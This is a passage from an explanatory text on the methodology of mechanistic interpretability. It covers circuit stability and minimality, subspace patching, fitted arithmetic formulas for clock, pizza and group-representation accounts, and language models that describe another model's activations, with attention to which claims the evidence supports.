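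Rai and colleagues then looked for the same problem within single tasks. They wrote variants of each task, such as IOI prompts with two or three people, and tested whether a circuit from one variant worked on another. Of 136 pairs, 43 transferred in both directions, 86 in one direction and 7 in neither. In one model, a circuit for finding the first object in a list scored 0.93 on that task but 0.27 when the question was about the eighth object.

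The seven pairs are the strongest evidence that one task can involve several mechanisms. Transfer in one direction is ambiguous, since one mechanism may contain the other. The researchers estimated their margin of error by resampling the test prompts, not the prompts they had used to find the circuits, so some of the smaller failures may come from an unstable circuit search.

To address this, they propose grouping the prompts by which connections seem to matter for each one, then finding a separate circuit for each group. They treat the groups as hypotheses about different mechanisms, which still need testing.

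### How much circuits vary

The XOR network had 85 perfect circuits, so many circuits can fit the same behaviour. Méloux and colleagues found the same problem when they repeated the search on other tiny networks. None had exactly one valid circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one valid match between an algorithm and a set of neurons.

Nobody can list every circuit in a language model, but researchers can repeat a search and see how much the result changes. In a later study, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, did this with three models and three tasks, including IOI. They made 100 new datasets by drawing prompts at random from the original one, with repeats allowed (a bootstrap), and ran the search on each. To compare two circuits, they used the Jaccard index of their sets of connections:

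$$J(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

The average was 0.561, which means that two circuits of equal size would share about 72% of their connections. Circuits from newly generated prompts were more alike, averaging 0.790, and those from paraphrased prompts averaged 0.799. A bootstrap dataset leaves out more than a third of the original prompts on average, so the 0.561 figure may exaggerate how much a circuit would change in a new study.

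In GPT-2 small, the effect of ablating a connection varied between prompts, with a standard deviation of about half the mean. Most fast search methods estimate this effect from gradients instead of measuring it, and the standard deviation of these estimates was often larger than their mean. The search then applies a cutoff to each connection's average effect, so a slight change in that average can move the connection into or out of the circuit.

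Settings that papers rarely discuss can matter even more. On the greater-than task in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, two versions of the same search method found circuits of 28 and 10 connections, with only three in common. Both circuits disagreed with the full model on about a fifth of the prompts, so their error rates gave no reason to prefer either. On IOI, the overlap could be as low as one connection out of 14. But the IOI circuits for this model disagreed with it on at least 69% of the prompts, so their differences are weak evidence of how stable a good circuit would be.

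Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average Jaccard index is above 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap datasets. They caution that instability doesn't prove that several circuits are equally valid, since more data or better estimates might reduce it. Their index counts all connections equally, so a circuit could score low even if its core is stable and only its peripheral connections change.

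Overlap figures can also mislead when heads have tied scores. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, compared two transformers that predict steps in computer-checked proofs, one ordinary and one with 75% of its weights fixed at zero. They picked the ten top-scoring attention heads in each and found an average Jaccard index of 0.666, or about eight heads in common. But many heads had tied scores, and the program broke ties by listing order, which favoured the same heads in both models. When Sheng and Fu broke the ties at random, the index fell to 0.028. A claim that the two models rely on mostly the same heads, based on the first figure, would have reflected the listing order.

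High overlap can also be close to chance. Extracting a circuit from the same model twice gave an overlap index of 0.78 to 0.80 for groups of connections, but random selections of the same size reached 0.75 to 0.77. An overlap figure therefore needs a random baseline for comparison.

### What it costs to say "smallest"

"Three heads are enough" and "no fewer than three heads are enough" sound like two halves of one finding, but the second is much harder to establish. He and colleagues worked out the difference in cost, using the same replacement test and 90% threshold as in their GPT-2 experiments. If $\mu_S$ is the success rate of a set of heads $S$ on this test, the two claims are

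$$\exists S \text{ with } |S| \le k : \mu_S > 0.9 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \forall S \text{ with } |S| < k : \mu_S \le 0.9 .$$

To show that some set of at most $k$ heads is enough, researchers need only one example, called a witness. It doesn't matter how they found it or how many other sets exist, as long as they test it on new prompts. To show that no smaller set is enough, they need evidence against every smaller set. A model with 336 heads has 56,280 pairs and about 6.3 million sets of three.

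He and colleagues tested both kinds of claim on seven language models with 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters, allowing a 5% chance of certifying a false claim. They certified 220 of 223 claims that a small set was enough, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions each. Ruling out all the single heads in a model took about 1,000 interventions, and ruling out all the pairs took 100,000 to 300,000. They could state the exact size of the smallest set in six of the 16 combinations of model and task. For recalling a country's capital, the smallest set had two heads in a model with 1.5 billion parameters but three in the models from the same family with 0.5 and 3 billion, although all three models were at least 99.9% accurate.

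The number of interventions needed to certify a set also grows with the inverse square of the gap between its success rate and the threshold. With a 90% threshold, certifying a set that succeeds 91% of the time takes about four times as many interventions as certifying one that succeeds 92% of the time.

A common shortcut is to test many sets on the same batch of prompts and report one that passed. If many sets are just below the threshold, one may pass by luck. In GPT-2-sized models, when claims were false by half a percentage point, this shortcut accepted them 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% of the time with 2,000. The certification method accepted none of these claims in 3,600 trials.

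Finding one circuit that is enough justifies writing "a circuit" but not "the circuit". To justify "the", researchers have to check the alternatives, which is sometimes possible. In each of five models with GPT-2 small's architecture, He and colleagues checked every pair among the 144 heads and found exactly one that was enough. "The pair of heads that carries the answer" is therefore accurate for those models, at that threshold and with that kind of intervention, though it doesn't identify the algorithm the heads carry out.

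### Patching a direction inside a component

The experiments above ablate or replace whole components and connections. Researchers also patch a single direction within a component's activations, leaving the rest unchanged, to find where the model stores a piece of information. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argue that this can lead researchers to the wrong place, because the patch may create an effect that the component doesn't normally have.

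They illustrate the problem with a tiny network that copies its input $x$. It computes three hidden values, $h = (x, 0, x)$, and then the output

$$y = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2 \cdot h_2 + 1 \cdot h_3 = x .$$

The value $h_1$ has no effect on the output. The value $h_2$ could affect it but is zero in every normal run, and $h_3$ copies the input to the output. Suppose the input is 1, and someone patches in activations from a run with input 5, but only along the direction halfway between $h_1$ and $h_2$. The two runs differ by 4 in $h_1$, and the patch adds half of this difference to each of $h_1$ and $h_2$. The hidden values change from $(1, 0, 1)$ to $(3, 2, 1)$, and the output becomes $2 \cdot 2 + 1 = 5$. The patch worked only by activating $h_2$, a normally dormant pathway, even though the result makes it look as if this direction carried the input.

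Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small. They trained a direction in the layer-8 MLP block so that patching it would change which name position the model treats as correct. Patching this direction reduced the logit difference by 46.7% on average, but patching the whole block increased it by 8%. At least three quarters of the dimensions of the block's activations have no effect on its output. Removing the part of the direction that lies in those dimensions shrank the reduction to 13.5%. By contrast, patching a direction in the residual stream after layer 8 reduced the logit difference by 140.7%, so that the model preferred the wrong name on average, and by 127.5% after the same kind of removal.

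Wu, Geiger and colleagues, who developed the training method, disagreed in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They applied the removal test to the direction of $h_3$, which everyone accepts as sound in the tiny network. Patching from 1 to 5 should give 5, but after the removal it gives only 1.8, so the test would reject a correct explanation. Makelov and colleagues had already acknowledged that the distinction is artificial in this network, because rotating the coordinates swaps the roles of the directions. But they argue that in a real model such a rotation would have to mix the activations of different components.

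Wu and colleagues also object to the measure of success. Patching the MLP direction changed the model's preferred name in only 4.2% of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. The original view is that a 46.7% change matters even if the answer stays the same, because several components often contribute to the same task, and three effects of this size would reverse the answer.

The two sides agree about where the information is. When Wu and colleagues ran their own search, patching the residual stream after layer 8 changed the answer as intended in about 70% of cases, while patching the MLP block did so in 4%. They concluded that the block carries hardly any information about the names' positions. The two sides still disagree about whether the method misled anyone and whether "illusion" is a fair word for it.

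The most useful check when writing up such an experiment is to compare the direction's effect with that of the whole component. If a direction has a large effect but the component that contains it has none, the sentence "This block encodes the names' positions" needs more support. The comparison isn't conclusive, because the block could contain two signals that normally cancel each other. Makelov and colleagues consider this possible but unlikely to occur in as many layers as their results would require.

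### Editing a fact and locating it

A similar problem affects claims about where a model stores facts. Meng and colleagues (2022) used a form of activation patching to locate the parts of a GPT model that recall a fact, such as the Eiffel Tower being in Paris. They then changed facts by editing the weights there. The edit was a rank-one change, which adds the product of two vectors to a weight matrix:

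$$W' = W + a\,b^{\top}$$

When the layer's input points along $b$, the edit adds a multiple of $a$ to the layer's output. If $b$ matches the model's activations for "Eiffel Tower" and $a$ favours "Rome", the model will answer "Rome".

A successful edit is not evidence that the fact was stored in the edited weights. Hase and colleagues (2023) found that such edits also work in layers where the localisation method did not place the fact. Their result leaves open whether the localisation was correct.

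Makelov and colleagues show that patching one direction in an MLP layer is approximately equivalent to a rank-one edit of the layer's weights. They propose that an edit can therefore work by activating a dormant pathway, even if the layer normally has nothing to do with the fact being edited.

Wu and colleagues criticise the experiment behind this explanation because it trained and tested each direction on the same single pair of facts. Such a direction might only produce the new answer. They recommend training on many facts and testing on others. Their criticism is a good reason to doubt how much we can learn about factual recall from the patching results, but Hase and colleagues' finding about edits doesn't depend on those results.

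A successful edit supports the claim "Changing this layer's weights made the model answer *Rome*." The claim "The model stores the Eiffel Tower's location in this layer" needs more evidence. A more demanding test is whether the edit also changes related answers, such as which country the tower is in. According to Makelov and colleagues, other researchers have found that edits to a single fact often fail this test.

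## Turning a fitted formula into a claim about the algorithm

Researchers sometimes summarise a network with an equation instead of a circuit. They fit a formula with a few adjustable constants to the network's weights, activations or logits. If the fit is good, they may write that the network computes its answers by that formula. This is a claim about the network's algorithm, meaning the steps between input and output, but the fit only measures how closely the formula matches the values it was fitted to. As with the two XOR algorithms, a formula can match the output without matching the steps.

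Most of the documented cases come from arithmetic, where researchers know every right answer and can write down the candidate algorithms exactly.

### Two formulas for addition modulo 5

Addition modulo 5 keeps only the remainder after division by 5, so 2 + 4 gives 1. Networks trained on this kind of task often arrange the numbers evenly around a circle, like the hours on a clock. The number $a$ sits at the angle $wa$, where $w = 2\pi/5$, or 72°.

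*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) compares two algorithms that start from such a circle. The clock algorithm, which Nanda and other researchers had described earlier, adds the two angles. For 2 and 4, this gives 144° + 288° = 432°, which is a full turn plus 72°, the position of 1. The pizza algorithm instead takes the midpoint between the two points. For 2 and 4, this lies in the direction of 216°, and doubling that angle also gives 432°. But the midpoint is inside the circle, and the answer gets weaker as the midpoint gets closer to the centre.

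The logits for a candidate answer $c$ are

$$Q_{\text{clock}} = \cos(w(a+b-c)), \qquad Q_{\text{pizza}} = \left|\cos\!\left(\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\right| \cos(w(a+b-c)).$$

For $a = 2$ and $b = 4$, the extra factor in the pizza formula is about 0.31:

| Candidate answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clock logit | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 |
| Pizza logit | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.10 | −0.25 | −0.25 |

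Both formulas peak at 1, so the answer doesn't show which one the network follows. The height of the peak doesn't show it either, at least not from a single sum, because a network can multiply all its logits by any constant. The difference appears when we compare sums that have the same answer:

| Sum with the answer 1 | 3 + 3 | 0 + 1 | 2 + 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference $a - b$ | 0 | −1 | −2 |
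| Clock logit for 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Pizza logit for 1 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.31 |

The logit for the correct answer is the same for every input in the clock algorithm, but depends on $a - b$ in the pizza algorithm. Anyone claiming that a network uses one of these algorithms therefore has to check whether its correct-answer logit depends on $a - b$.

The two algorithms also need different operations. Adding angles relies on identities such as $\cos(x+y) = \cos x \cos y - \sin x \sin y$, so the network has to multiply values from one input by values from the other, which attention can do. The pizza algorithm needs only absolute values, which are easy to build from ReLU neurons (a ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero).

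### A wrong formula that explains 75% of the variance

Zhong and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on addition modulo 59. Model A had attention weights fixed to a constant, and Model B had standard attention. Both models arranged the numbers in circles, so someone who looked only at the circles could have written "this network uses the clock algorithm" about either.

The researchers then kept one of Model A's circles at a time, removed all other information about the inputs, and compared all 205,379 logits with both formulas. The pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance, and the clock formula about 75%. Someone who hadn't thought of the pizza formula could see 75% as a success.

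A high figure for the wrong formula is to be expected here, because the two formulas share the factor $\cos(w(a+b-c))$. Suppose a network followed the pizza formula exactly. If the differences $a - b$ are spread evenly, the squared correlation between its logits and the clock formula would be

$$\frac{(2/\pi)^2}{1/2} = \frac{8}{\pi^2} \approx 0.81.$$

Other tests separated the two models more sharply. One compares how a logit responds to small changes in the numbers that represent $a$ and in those that represent $b$. The pizza algorithm adds the two inputs, so the effects should be the same, but the clock algorithm multiplies them, so the effects should usually differ. The similarity was 99.4% in Model A and 33.4% in Model B. With only one circle left, Model A's accuracy was 32.8% and fell to zero at certain values of $a - b$, while Model B's accuracy did not depend on $a - b$.

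The clock formula doesn't describe Model B perfectly, though. When one circle was isolated, the logit for the correct answer varied with $a + b$, which neither formula predicts. Zhong and colleagues suspect that the last step of the algorithm becomes unreliable when the other circles are missing.

"Clock" and "pizza" also don't cover every possibility. Some networks may use both algorithms at once, with different circles for each. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that solved the task had circular arrangements, and the share was 6% to 12% for networks with two to four layers. Others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left the algorithms of those networks for future work.

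Even "pizza" describes a pattern in the output more than a fixed series of steps. Zhong and colleagues prove that the factor $\cos(w(a-b)/2)$ appears whenever a function treats the two inputs alike and only adds up their sines and cosines. They give a simple two-part example of how a network might finish the computation, but they observed something more complicated in trained networks. They therefore define the algorithm by the factor, not the circuit. A claim close to the evidence would be "With one circle isolated, the pizza formula explains 99% of the variance in Model A's logits, and the clock formula explains 75%."

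### Two explanations of the same networks

A longer dispute concerns networks that learn to combine the elements of a group. A group is a set with a rule that combines any two elements into an element of the set. One element leaves every element it is combined with unchanged, every element has an inverse that undoes it, and the placement of brackets doesn't affect the result. The numbers 0 to 4 form a group under addition modulo 5. The group $S_5$ consists of the 120 ways to rearrange five objects, and combining two rearrangements means carrying out one after the other. The networks in the dispute have a single hidden layer of ReLU neurons, receive two elements, $a$ and $b$, and must output their combination, $ab$.

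A representation assigns a matrix to each element of a group so that multiplying the matrices for $a$ and $b$ gives the matrix for $ab$, or $\rho(a)\rho(b) = \rho(ab)$. For addition modulo 5, the matrices can be rotations by multiples of 72°. $S_5$ has a "sign" representation, which is 1 for rearrangements made of an even number of swaps and −1 for the others. It also has a "standard" representation with 4×4 matrices.

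Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that the networks turn $a$ and $b$ into such matrices, multiply them, and score each candidate answer $c$ by

$$\text{tr}\big(\rho(a)\,\rho(b)\,\rho(c^{-1})\big).$$

Here $c^{-1}$ is the element that undoes $c$, and tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The score is highest when $c = ab$, because the three matrices then cancel out. For modular addition, the formula reduces to $2\cos(w(a+b-c))$, which is the clock formula.

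The evidence was substantial. In the main network for $S_5$, the trace formula with the sign and standard representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits. The weights that read the inputs consisted almost entirely of these two representations, and the neurons' activations contained the entries of $\rho(ab)$. When Chughtai and colleagues ablated that part of the activations for the standard representation, the loss rose from almost zero to 7.55, which is worse than random guessing. They repeated a shorter version of the analysis on seven groups and two architectures and concluded, "All our networks implement the GCR algorithm" (GCR is their name for composition via representations).

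They did not fully explain the multiplication. Their explanation of how ReLU neurons could multiply covered only one-dimensional representations, such as the sign, where the matrices are single numbers. In the neurons associated with the standard representation, $\rho(ab)$ accounted for 11.3% of the variance, while $\rho(a)$ and $\rho(b)$ together accounted for 76.7%.

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained the same kind of network and reached a different conclusion. Their account depends on subgroups, which are parts of a group that are groups themselves. One subgroup of $S_5$ contains the 24 rearrangements that leave the fifth object in place. Combining every member of a subgroup with the same element of the group gives a coset. The cosets of this subgroup divide the 120 rearrangements into five sets of 24, according to where the fifth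 object ends up.

Stander and colleagues noticed that almost every neuron received nearly the same input from all the members of a coset. A typical neuron adds two numbers between −4 and 4, one for the first rearrangement and one for the second. Their sum is zero exactly when the combined rearrangement makes a particular move, such as object 1 to place 5, so if the neuron is active, the network can rule out that move. There are 25 combinations of object and place, and knowing which ones to rule out is enough to identify the answer. On this account, the network never multiplies 4×4 matrices.

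They then went through the evidence for composition via representations:

| Original evidence | What Stander and colleagues found |
|---|---|
| The logits match the trace formula | A network that counts shared cosets would give logits that correlate with it too |
| The weights store the representation matrices | They found this only for the sign representation; other weights favour certain representations because they are constant on cosets |
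| The neurons multiply the matrices | They could not find this, except for the sign representation |
| Ablating the relevant parts ruins performance | The coset account predicts the same |

Some results were evidence against the first account, which was based on representations. Neurons that track the same coset had similar output weights, with an average correlation of 81.4%. For neurons that track different subgroups of the same type, the average was −0.2%, even though these neurons often share a representation. In another test, replacing the ReLU with an absolute value lowered the loss. This should happen if the network detects whether two numbers cancel, because a ReLU outputs zero for negative sums, but the representation account gives no reason to expect it.

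Both teams had the same formula for the logits and largely the same facts about the weights. Stander and colleagues wrote that they had "completely" reverse engineered the network, but this claim turned out to be too strong.

### The structure that both accounts missed

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, a different team from the critics of Makelov and colleagues, found a pattern that connects the two accounts. In the standard representation of $S_5$, there are five evenly spaced vectors that the matrices only shuffle among themselves. The network learns such a set of vectors and uses a neuron, or several that add up to one, for every pair $(u, v)$ from the set. The combined contribution to the logit of $c$ is

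$$-\sum_{u,v} \big(u^\top \rho(c)\, v\big)\;\text{ReLU}\big[u^\top \rho(a)\, p - p^\top \rho(b)\, v\big],$$

where $p$ is a fixed vector that all these neurons share. The ReLU part reads the two inputs, and the first bracket is the neuron's output weight for $c$. Since the matrices only shuffle the vectors, summing over all pairs gives a total that depends on nothing but $a^{-1}cb^{-1}$, which measures how the candidate differs from the right answer. The network therefore treats all 14,400 input pairs alike.

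The earlier teams had each described a real property of single neurons, one involving representations and the other involving cosets. Wu and colleagues prove that a neuron's input weights come from such a set of vectors exactly when they have both properties. But neither property shows how the neurons work together.

The new account also explains a puzzling result from the first paper. $S_5$ has two representations with 4×4 matrices, and Chughtai and colleagues had found that networks learn the standard one much more often. The smallest set has five vectors for the standard representation and ten for the other, so complete circuits need 25 and 100 neurons respectively.

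### Proving accuracy from an explanation

Wu and colleagues repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network where they knew the coset account could not hold, and the results were in the same direction as before. Passing the usual intervention tests was therefore weak evidence for the account.

They used a stricter test, which other researchers had introduced for a different task. It asks whether an explanation is good enough to prove that the network is accurate without running the network on every input. The steps are:

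1. Build an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. For each input pair, calculate the smallest possible lead of the right answer over any other in the idealised network.
3. Calculate the most by which the real network could reduce that lead, given how far its weights are from the idealised ones.
4. Count the pairs for which the lead is larger than the possible reduction. The real network must be right on those pairs, so their share is a proved lower bound on its accuracy.

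Suppose the right answer leads by 5 in the idealised network. If the real network can reduce that lead by at most 3, its answer is certainly right. If it could reduce the lead by 6, its answer may still be right, but the explanation doesn't prove that it is.

The program has to return a valid bound whatever explanation it receives, so a false explanation leads to a low bound, not a false proof. Researchers could get a perfect bound with no explanation by trying every input, so an explanation also has to reduce computation. The program based on the new account took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for trying every input. It was faster partly because the idealised network treats all inputs alike, so checking one pair is enough for the second step.

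Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on $S_5$, and trying every input showed that their mean accuracy was 100%. These are the bounds that the explanations could prove:

| Explanation | Networks | Mean proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Cosets | All 100 | 0% |
| Sets of vectors | All 100 | 50.4% |
| Sets of vectors | The 55% that fit the account on inspection | 91.7% |

The bound was close to 100% for about half of the networks and zero for most of the others. Since 55% of 91.7% is 50.4%, the networks that did not fit contributed almost nothing to the mean. The 50.4% therefore doesn't mean that the account explains half of what each network does. An accurate summary is that the account proves at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks.

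The remaining networks also solve the task, but nobody has fully explained how. In some of them, the vector $p$ differs between neurons. In others, some pairs of vectors are missing, and Wu and colleagues speculate that these networks approximate the full sum in another way. The failed proofs revealed that the explanation was incomplete for these networks, even though all 100 networks have the two properties that the earlier papers described. Finding those properties in a network therefore doesn't guarantee that the explanation is complete.

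The 0% for cosets supports the claim "the coset account did not yield a useful bound", but not "the coset account is false". Someone has to translate the informal explanation into a program, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their translation may have been too pessimistic wherever the coset account left details open. For example, the account includes little about the output weights and omits the bias terms.

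A high bound shows only that the real network is close enough to the idealised one to get the same answers right. It doesn't rule out a second explanation with an equally good bound, because several circuits can fit the same behaviour. The method also becomes harder to apply as networks grow, and these networks had one hidden layer and a task with a complete mathematical description.

### One algorithm or several for modular addition

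One way to reconcile two accounts of a network that seem to conflict is to look for a more general description that covers both. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) do this for the clock and pizza accounts in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*.

The argument starts from the Chinese remainder theorem, which shows how to identify a number from several remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13. Each remainder narrows the answer to a coset, and the cosets have only one number in common.

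A neuron can provide a clue of this kind if its input follows a wave. In addition modulo 66, a neuron whose wave repeats 11 times responds identically to numbers with the same remainder after division by 6, so it responds to exact cosets. Because 67 is prime, no such cosets exist in addition modulo 67, and the neuron responds to a set of numbers that are nearly equivalent for its wave. McCracken and colleagues call this set an approximate coset. They prove that a network can find the right answer by combining randomly chosen waves, and that the number of waves needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus.

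They trained networks with one to four layers, including the clock and pizza designs of Zhong and colleagues. After they reordered the numbers to account for the different wave frequencies, neurons from all the designs looked alike. They concluded that the networks "universally implement" one abstract algorithm, and that the clock and the pizza are two ways of carrying it out.

This doesn't contradict the earlier work, since the two papers describe the networks at different levels. McCracken and colleagues compare this to a standard search algorithm that programmers can implement with different data structures. The general description unifies results that seemed unrelated, but it predicts less about any one network. Someone who knows only that a network combines approximate cosets cannot tell whether its logits depend on $a - b$.

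The word "universally" also needs care. The proofs assume that each neuron follows a wave of a single frequency. McCracken and colleagues found this in the networks they trained, but the networks that Zhong and colleagues could not describe with circles are an obvious place to look for exceptions. "The networks we trained all combine approximate cosets" is easier to defend than a claim about neural networks in general.

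### Helices and heuristics in language models

Inferring an algorithm from a fitted formula is riskier for language models because they learn arithmetic from ordinary text, and researchers cannot check every input or write down the full computation.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied how three models add two numbers from 0 to 99. They fitted the activations for each number with a straight line plus circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. A line and a circle together form a helix, so they call this a generalised helix. They tested the fit by activation patching. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, patching in the fitted helix raised the logit of the correct answer by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the complete activations. A general-purpose fit with the same number of components raised it by 6.13. This is good evidence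 that GPT-J uses the information in the helix to add.

They also found that a helix for $a + b$ fits the activations at the end of the prompt. Producing this helix is the central step of the clock algorithm, so they took the result as "compelling evidence that all three models use the Clock algorithm".

That conclusion goes further than the fit, because the helices describe only the inputs and the sum, not the steps between them. If the model stores numbers as helices, any method of addition would end with a helix for the sum. Even the pizza algorithm produces a vector that points in the direction for $a + b$, although its length depends on $a - b$. Kantamneni and Tegmark acknowledge that they could not isolate the trigonometric multiplication in the model and don't know the exact mechanism. They add that the clock could be one of several methods the models use, and that the helix for the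 sum had a weaker effect in Llama 3.1 8B than in the other two models. A sentence that fits the evidence would be "GPT-J represents numbers on a helix and uses this representation when it adds."

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), by Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, proposes instead that language models have no single algorithm for arithmetic but rely on a "bag of heuristics", in which each neuron responds to a simple pattern and raises the logits of matching answers. For example, one neuron in layer 30 has two labels, one for results from 4 to 6 and one for the digit pattern 005. The three numbers it promotes most, "5", "005" and "05", fit well, but the rest of its top ten includes 948, 891 and 349, which fit neither label. Labels for heuristics therefore need the same checks as labels for features.

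### Months on a circle, sums in base 10

Questions like "What month is six months after August?" provide the clearest case of a correct fit that suggests the wrong algorithm. Language models represent the months in a circle, which suggests that they answer by moving six steps around it, using a clock algorithm with 12 hours.

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that Llama 3.1 8B instead adds 6 and 8 to get 14, as in ordinary addition, and later converts 14 to February.

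The first sign was that the model combines the month and the number of steps in layer 18, at the end of the prompt, but the researchers could not reliably find a circle of months at that position until layers 22 to 25.

The stronger evidence comes from patching between different tasks. When Feucht and colleagues copied the relevant part of the activations from a question about months into an ordinary sum, the model produced the predicted number in over 60% of cases. That figure includes answers that were exactly 100 too high, an error they can only partly explain. Sums of 3 and 15 produced different numbers, even though both lead to March. If the model had already worked out the month by moving around the circle, the two should have looked the same. Patching also worked in the other direction, with the activations from "6 + 8" making the model answer "February".

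When the model named the wrong month for questions like "twenty months after October", patching revealed that it had still calculated the correct sum, here 30, in 63% of cases. Claiming that "the model can't add twenty to October" would therefore attribute the error to the wrong step.

*Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) later tested this account by training a model further on the months task and measuring which circles became clearer. If the model could benefit from a 12-month circle at this stage, training might have strengthened one. Only the circles that suit base 10, such as those that repeat every 2, 5 or 10 numbers, became clearer.

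Feucht and colleagues also identified 28 neurons in layer 18 that take part in the addition. Setting them to zero reduced the model's accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%. Keeping them and removing all the other neurons in that layer's MLP block left accuracy at 86%. The researchers caution that the mechanism may not exist in other models. They also did not study how the model turns 14 into February.

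These neurons suggest that the rival accounts of arithmetic overlap. Two of them respond to whether the sum is odd or even, and without them the model shifts some probability to neighbouring numbers. Researchers could describe these same measurements as a heuristic about even results or as the circle that repeats every two numbers. The remaining disagreement is whether the neurons form one coordinated procedure. Feucht and colleagues found that neurons with the same period add up to an arrow pointing to the correct remainder, which looks coordinated.

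The accounts could also be right about different parts of the same computation. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, argue that language models usually reach an answer through several mechanisms in parallel, and that often no single one is essential. If that holds for addition, "the model uses the clock algorithm" and "the model uses heuristics" could each be partly true. But combining them is informative only if researchers measure how much each mechanism contributes, for example by ablating one and recording how many sums the model still gets right.

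Any of these formulas could also fail outside the tested range. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* (Barman, Naim and Asher, 2026) uses an example from the philosopher Saul Kripke. Someone who has only added numbers below 57 might be following the usual rule or a rule called "quus", which gives the same results below 57 and the answer 5 for everything else, and their past sums can't show which. In the paper's experiments, models that were almost perfect at adding numbers of the lengths they had trained on failed abruptly on longer ones. A formula fitted to sums of numbers up to 99 is evidence about how a model adds numbers in that range, and the sentence that reports the formula should state the range.

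## Explanations that a language model writes from activations

Feature labels and fitted formulas are based on evidence that a reader can inspect, such as a set of passages or a table of logits. In some newer tools, one language model (the describer) takes activations from another (the target) as input and writes a description of what they contain. This description is already a written claim, and it is equally fluent whether or not it is correct.

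### Training a describer to answer questions

LatentQA, which Pan and colleagues introduced in 2024, trains the describer on questions with known answers. Barez and colleagues outline the process:

1. A commercial language model writes a prompt that gives the target some property, such as an instruction to talk like a pirate. It also writes a question about that property and the answer.
2. The target reads the prompt, and researchers save its activations.
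3. They insert the activations into the describer, add the question, and train the describer to produce the answer.

Once the model is trained, researchers can insert new activations and ask it any question. An older method, Patchscopes, inserts the activations into an unmodified model, so it needs no training.

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained describers on about a million more varied examples. These included the LatentQA conversations, yes/no questions about texts, and an exercise in predicting up to 20 tokens that came before or after the activations. A query consists of a layer number, a row of placeholder tokens and a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" At each placeholder, the program scales an activation $v$ from the target to the length of the describer's own activation $h$ and adds it:

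$$h' = h + \|h\|\,\frac{v}{\|v\|}$$

In one test, the targets were versions of Google's Gemma-2-9B that had been trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. The describer had trained only on activations from the original model, and the prompts did not contain the word. It named the right word in 21% of cases, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. Karvonen and colleagues warn that the describer often answers even when its confidence is low, because it was not trained to express uncertainty.

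### Describing features and rebuilding activations

Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) apply the same idea to SAE features in *SAEVerbalizer*. Their describer receives a feature's direction but no example texts. They trained it on up to 48,000 labels from Neuronpedia, a public website for SAE features, and changed only the layers after the point where the direction enters. The trained describer can label a new feature without anyone running a large body of text through the target model.

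Meng and colleagues present this as a way to avoid superficial labels based on activating text. But the describer learned from Neuronpedia labels, which came from top-activating text, so it may have learned their errors too. The test has the same weakness because a language model judges whether each new label agrees with Neuronpedia's. The largest describer's agreement on a sample of the best-supported features was 56.1% at layer 16 and 24.5% at layer 53. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that agreement does not prove a label correct.

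Anthropic's natural language autoencoder (NLA) needs no questions and no feature labels. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained it in two stages:

1. Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and guessed what a language model would be "thinking" at the end of each. The describer learned to write these guesses from the target's activations, and a second model, the reconstructor, learned to produce the activations from the guesses.
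2. The describer then wrote its own explanations, and the reconstructor tried to rebuild each activation from the explanation alone. Reinforcement learning rewarded the describer when the error was small, while the reconstructor also learned to reduce it.

To use the system, researchers insert an activation and read the few short paragraphs that the describer writes. They measure the reconstruction by the fraction of variance explained,

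$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \hat h\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \bar h\|^2},$$

where $\hat h$ is the rebuilt activation and $\bar h$ the average one. The NLAs in the paper reached 0.6 to 0.8. Nothing in this objective requires the text to be true. It only has to let the reconstructor recover the numbers.

### Answers that do not come from the target's knowledge

Suppose the target processes a text about the United States, and the describer, when asked about the currency, answers "dollar". The target may have retrieved the currency, and the describer may have read it from the activations. The describer may instead have recovered only the words "United States" and added "dollar" from what it learned in training. It may also have produced "dollar" from the question alone. The answer is the same in all three cases, but only the first supports the sentence "The target's activations contain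 the currency."

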